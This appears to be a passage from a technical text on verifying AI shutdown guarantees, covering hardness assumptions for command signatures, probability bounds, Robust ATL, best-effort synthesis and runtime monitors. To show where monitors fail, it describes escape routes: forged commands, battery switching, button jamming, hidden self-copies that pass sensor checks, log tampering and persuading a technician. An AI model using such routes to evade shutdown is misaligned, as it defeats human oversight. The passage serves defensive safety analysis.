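Strictly speaking, the AI could forge a signature by guessing the key. A guess at a random 128-bit key succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. An ability claim has to hold against every listed action, so listing "guess the right key" would void the guarantee despite the tiny probability. The modeller therefore omits forgery and justifies the omission with the hardness assumption that no feasible computation has more than a negligible chance of forging a signature. Cryptographers generally cannot prove such assumptions, but they trust them because many people have tried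 to find fast attacks and failed.

That trust may need revision. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. According to the companies, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

The companies also said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. These standards are meant to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems.

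They named no algorithm, withheld their methods, and did not disclose how much computation an attack would need. An engineer therefore cannot use their statement to conclude that a particular shutdown system's signature scheme is broken or that an older scheme is unaffected. The statement that the post-quantum standards do not share these weaknesses also does not prove that those standards have no others.

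A guarantee that relied on one of the affected assumptions was always weaker than people thought. Checking its proof again would not reveal the problem, because the proof may contain no error. A modeller should therefore record which signature scheme each guarantee depends on, so that engineers know what to replace when new results appear. Engineers can also require two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, so that a forger has to break both. A direct wire from the button to the power switch avoids the assumption, if the AI cannot reach the wire.

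### What probabilities can add

Suppose a shutdown guarantee depends on five assumptions:

- The switch cuts the mains power.
- The machine has no battery.
- No copy of the AI can leave or has already left.
- The software that reads files has no exploitable errors.
- Nobody can forge a command.

If each of the five assumptions fails with probability at most 0.02, the probability that at least one fails is at most 5 × 0.02 = 0.10. The guarantee holds whenever all five assumptions hold, so it holds with probability at least 0.90.

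This bound is valid however the failures are related. If each failure probability is exactly 0.02 and the failures are independent, all five assumptions hold with probability 0.98⁵, or about 0.904. If the assumptions always fail together, that probability is 0.98. To reach 0.99 with the same bound, an engineer would have to reduce each failure probability to 0.002.

The addition remains valid even if the AI looks for an assumption that fails, because it will find none if all five are true of everything it can do. But its search can make the figure of 0.02 wrong if people estimated that figure from ordinary operation.

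For example, suppose inspectors find a forgotten storage device in the machine room on one day in fifty. An AI that tried to leave on a randomly chosen day would find a device with probability 0.02. If it could wait up to 100 days, and the days are independent, it would find at least one with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87. An AI that can persuade a technician to bring a device does not have to wait. The inspectors measured how often people leave devices behind by accident, which differs from the probability that an AI trying to leave will get one.

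The estimates can also all be wrong for the same reason. Engineers may have made them with a less capable AI in mind, and an upgrade could make several assumptions much more doubtful at once. Adding the estimates allows for failures with a common cause, but only if each 0.02 is still correct for the new system. A useful figure is an estimate of the chance that some behaviour available to this AI violates the assumption. Proofs and inspections of the machine give better grounds for such an estimate than a record of past failures. Hardness assumptions have no obvious record to count from, so any figure for them is mostly expert judgement.

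### Limiting the damage when an assumption fails

An ordinary claim of the form "if A always holds, then G always holds" requires nothing of the humans once A has failed. Robust ATL, which Murano, Neider and Zimmermann (2023), in *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, introduced, replaces true and false with five values. For "always p", where p is a simple proposition, they are:

| Value | When p holds |
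|---|---|
| **1111** | in every round |
| **0111** | in all but finitely many rounds |
| **0011** | in infinitely many rounds, but it also fails in infinitely many |
| **0001** | in at least one round, but only finitely many |
| **0000** | never |

The implication "if A, then G" has the value 1111 when G's value is at least as high as A's, and G's value otherwise. An ability claim has the highest value that the coalition can enforce.

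In one example, utility companies have to keep a power grid stable as long as every consumer stays within an agreed limit. Under the ordinary reading, a single violation by one consumer releases the companies from any further obligation. If the robust claim has the value 1111, finitely many violations by consumers can lead to only finitely many rounds of instability.

Let A be "the AI stays within its effect bound" and G be "the system is within reach". Suppose the AI violates the bound once and gets out of reach permanently. A has the value 0111, because it failed in only one round. G has the value 0001, because it held at the start and never again. Robust ATL therefore gives the implication the value 0001, which shows that the guarantee collapses after a single violation, whereas the ordinary version counts the implication as true.

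The values are coarse, however. "All but finitely many rounds" allows a billion bad rounds, and none of the values measures how much harm a bad round does. Robust ATL also lets humans satisfy the implication from A to G by making A fail, because if A never holds, its value is 0000 and G can have any value.

Model checking Robust ATL is PTIME-complete, as it is for ATL. But the grid claim needs the richer Robust ATL\*, because it places an implication between two "always" conditions under one strategy. Model checking Robust ATL\* is 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is for ATL\*, and can be far slower. Murano and colleagues left implementing the procedure for Robust ATL to future work.

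Humans also need to know what to do when none of their strategies is certain to succeed. *Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2021) compares strategies by the opposing strategies each one defeats. One strategy dominates another if it defeats every opposing strategy the other defeats, and at least one more. A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy dominates. Such a strategy always exists, and if any strategies are certain to succeed, the best-effort strategies are exactly those.

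In the earlier example with a button and a mains switch, suppose the AI can work, jam the button or switch to a battery. Pressing the button stops the system unless the AI jams the button, and cutting the mains stops the system unless the AI switches to a battery. Waiting never stops the system. Pressing the button and cutting the mains are therefore best-effort actions, but waiting is not.

The definition does not determine whether the human should press the button or cut the mains, but a second assumption can. If the engineers consider a battery very unlikely, they can first assume that the AI can only jam the button or work. Cutting the mains then always succeeds, so the human should do that. If the assumption is false, cutting the mains is still a best-effort action against the longer list of AI actions. This approach favours the human's best choice under the expected conditions while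 still accounting for less likely ones, but it covers only the AI actions that the engineers have listed.

### Checking the model while the system runs

A monitor can compare a running system with its model and raise an alarm when they disagree. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such monitors from verified models of physical systems, such as vehicles. Each monitor checks a condition on successive measurements, which the method derives from the model and proves correct. The safety proof still applies if the model allows the measured change; otherwise, the system switches to a fallback action.

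For example, the drone from the section on over-approximation has to stay within one metre of its target, and the proof assumes that wind moves it by at most one metre per round. Suppose it starts a round 0.5 metres to the right of the target, and the controller moves it 0.5 metres to the left. Without wind, it would end up at the target. If the monitor measures it 1.4 metres from the target, the wind must have moved it by 1.4 metres, so the assumption has failed.

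The alarm is correct, but the drone is already outside its limit. The engineer has to build in a margin to leave time for a response. If the safe limit were two metres from the target, the same alarm would come while the drone was still within it. The drone could then return or land, as long as the wind did not become too strong for the controller.

Another difficulty is that a monitor for an AI can check only what it measures. In the four-variable example, sensors can measure whether the machine has power and whether its network connection is up. No sensor on the machine can show whether a copy exists on another computer, and any reading of the other three variables is possible with or without a copy. An AI that creates a copy and keeps the other variables within their permitted values therefore passes the check. The log is a poor substitute for a sensor because the effect bound allows the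 AI to change it.

Engineers can instead monitor a step that must happen before a copy leaves. Suppose a copy can leave only through the network, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the connection comes up. In the earlier model, this alarm is too late because the AI can create a copy while the human is pressing the button.

The monitor becomes useful if copying takes longer. Suppose the AI's files fill one terabyte and the connection carries at most one gigabit per second. Sending everything then takes at least 8,000 seconds, or more than two hours, so a human who responds within minutes can cut the power before the copy is complete. This adds the assumption that a working copy needs the whole terabyte. If the AI could first send a small program that continued its work elsewhere, the human might have only seconds to respond.
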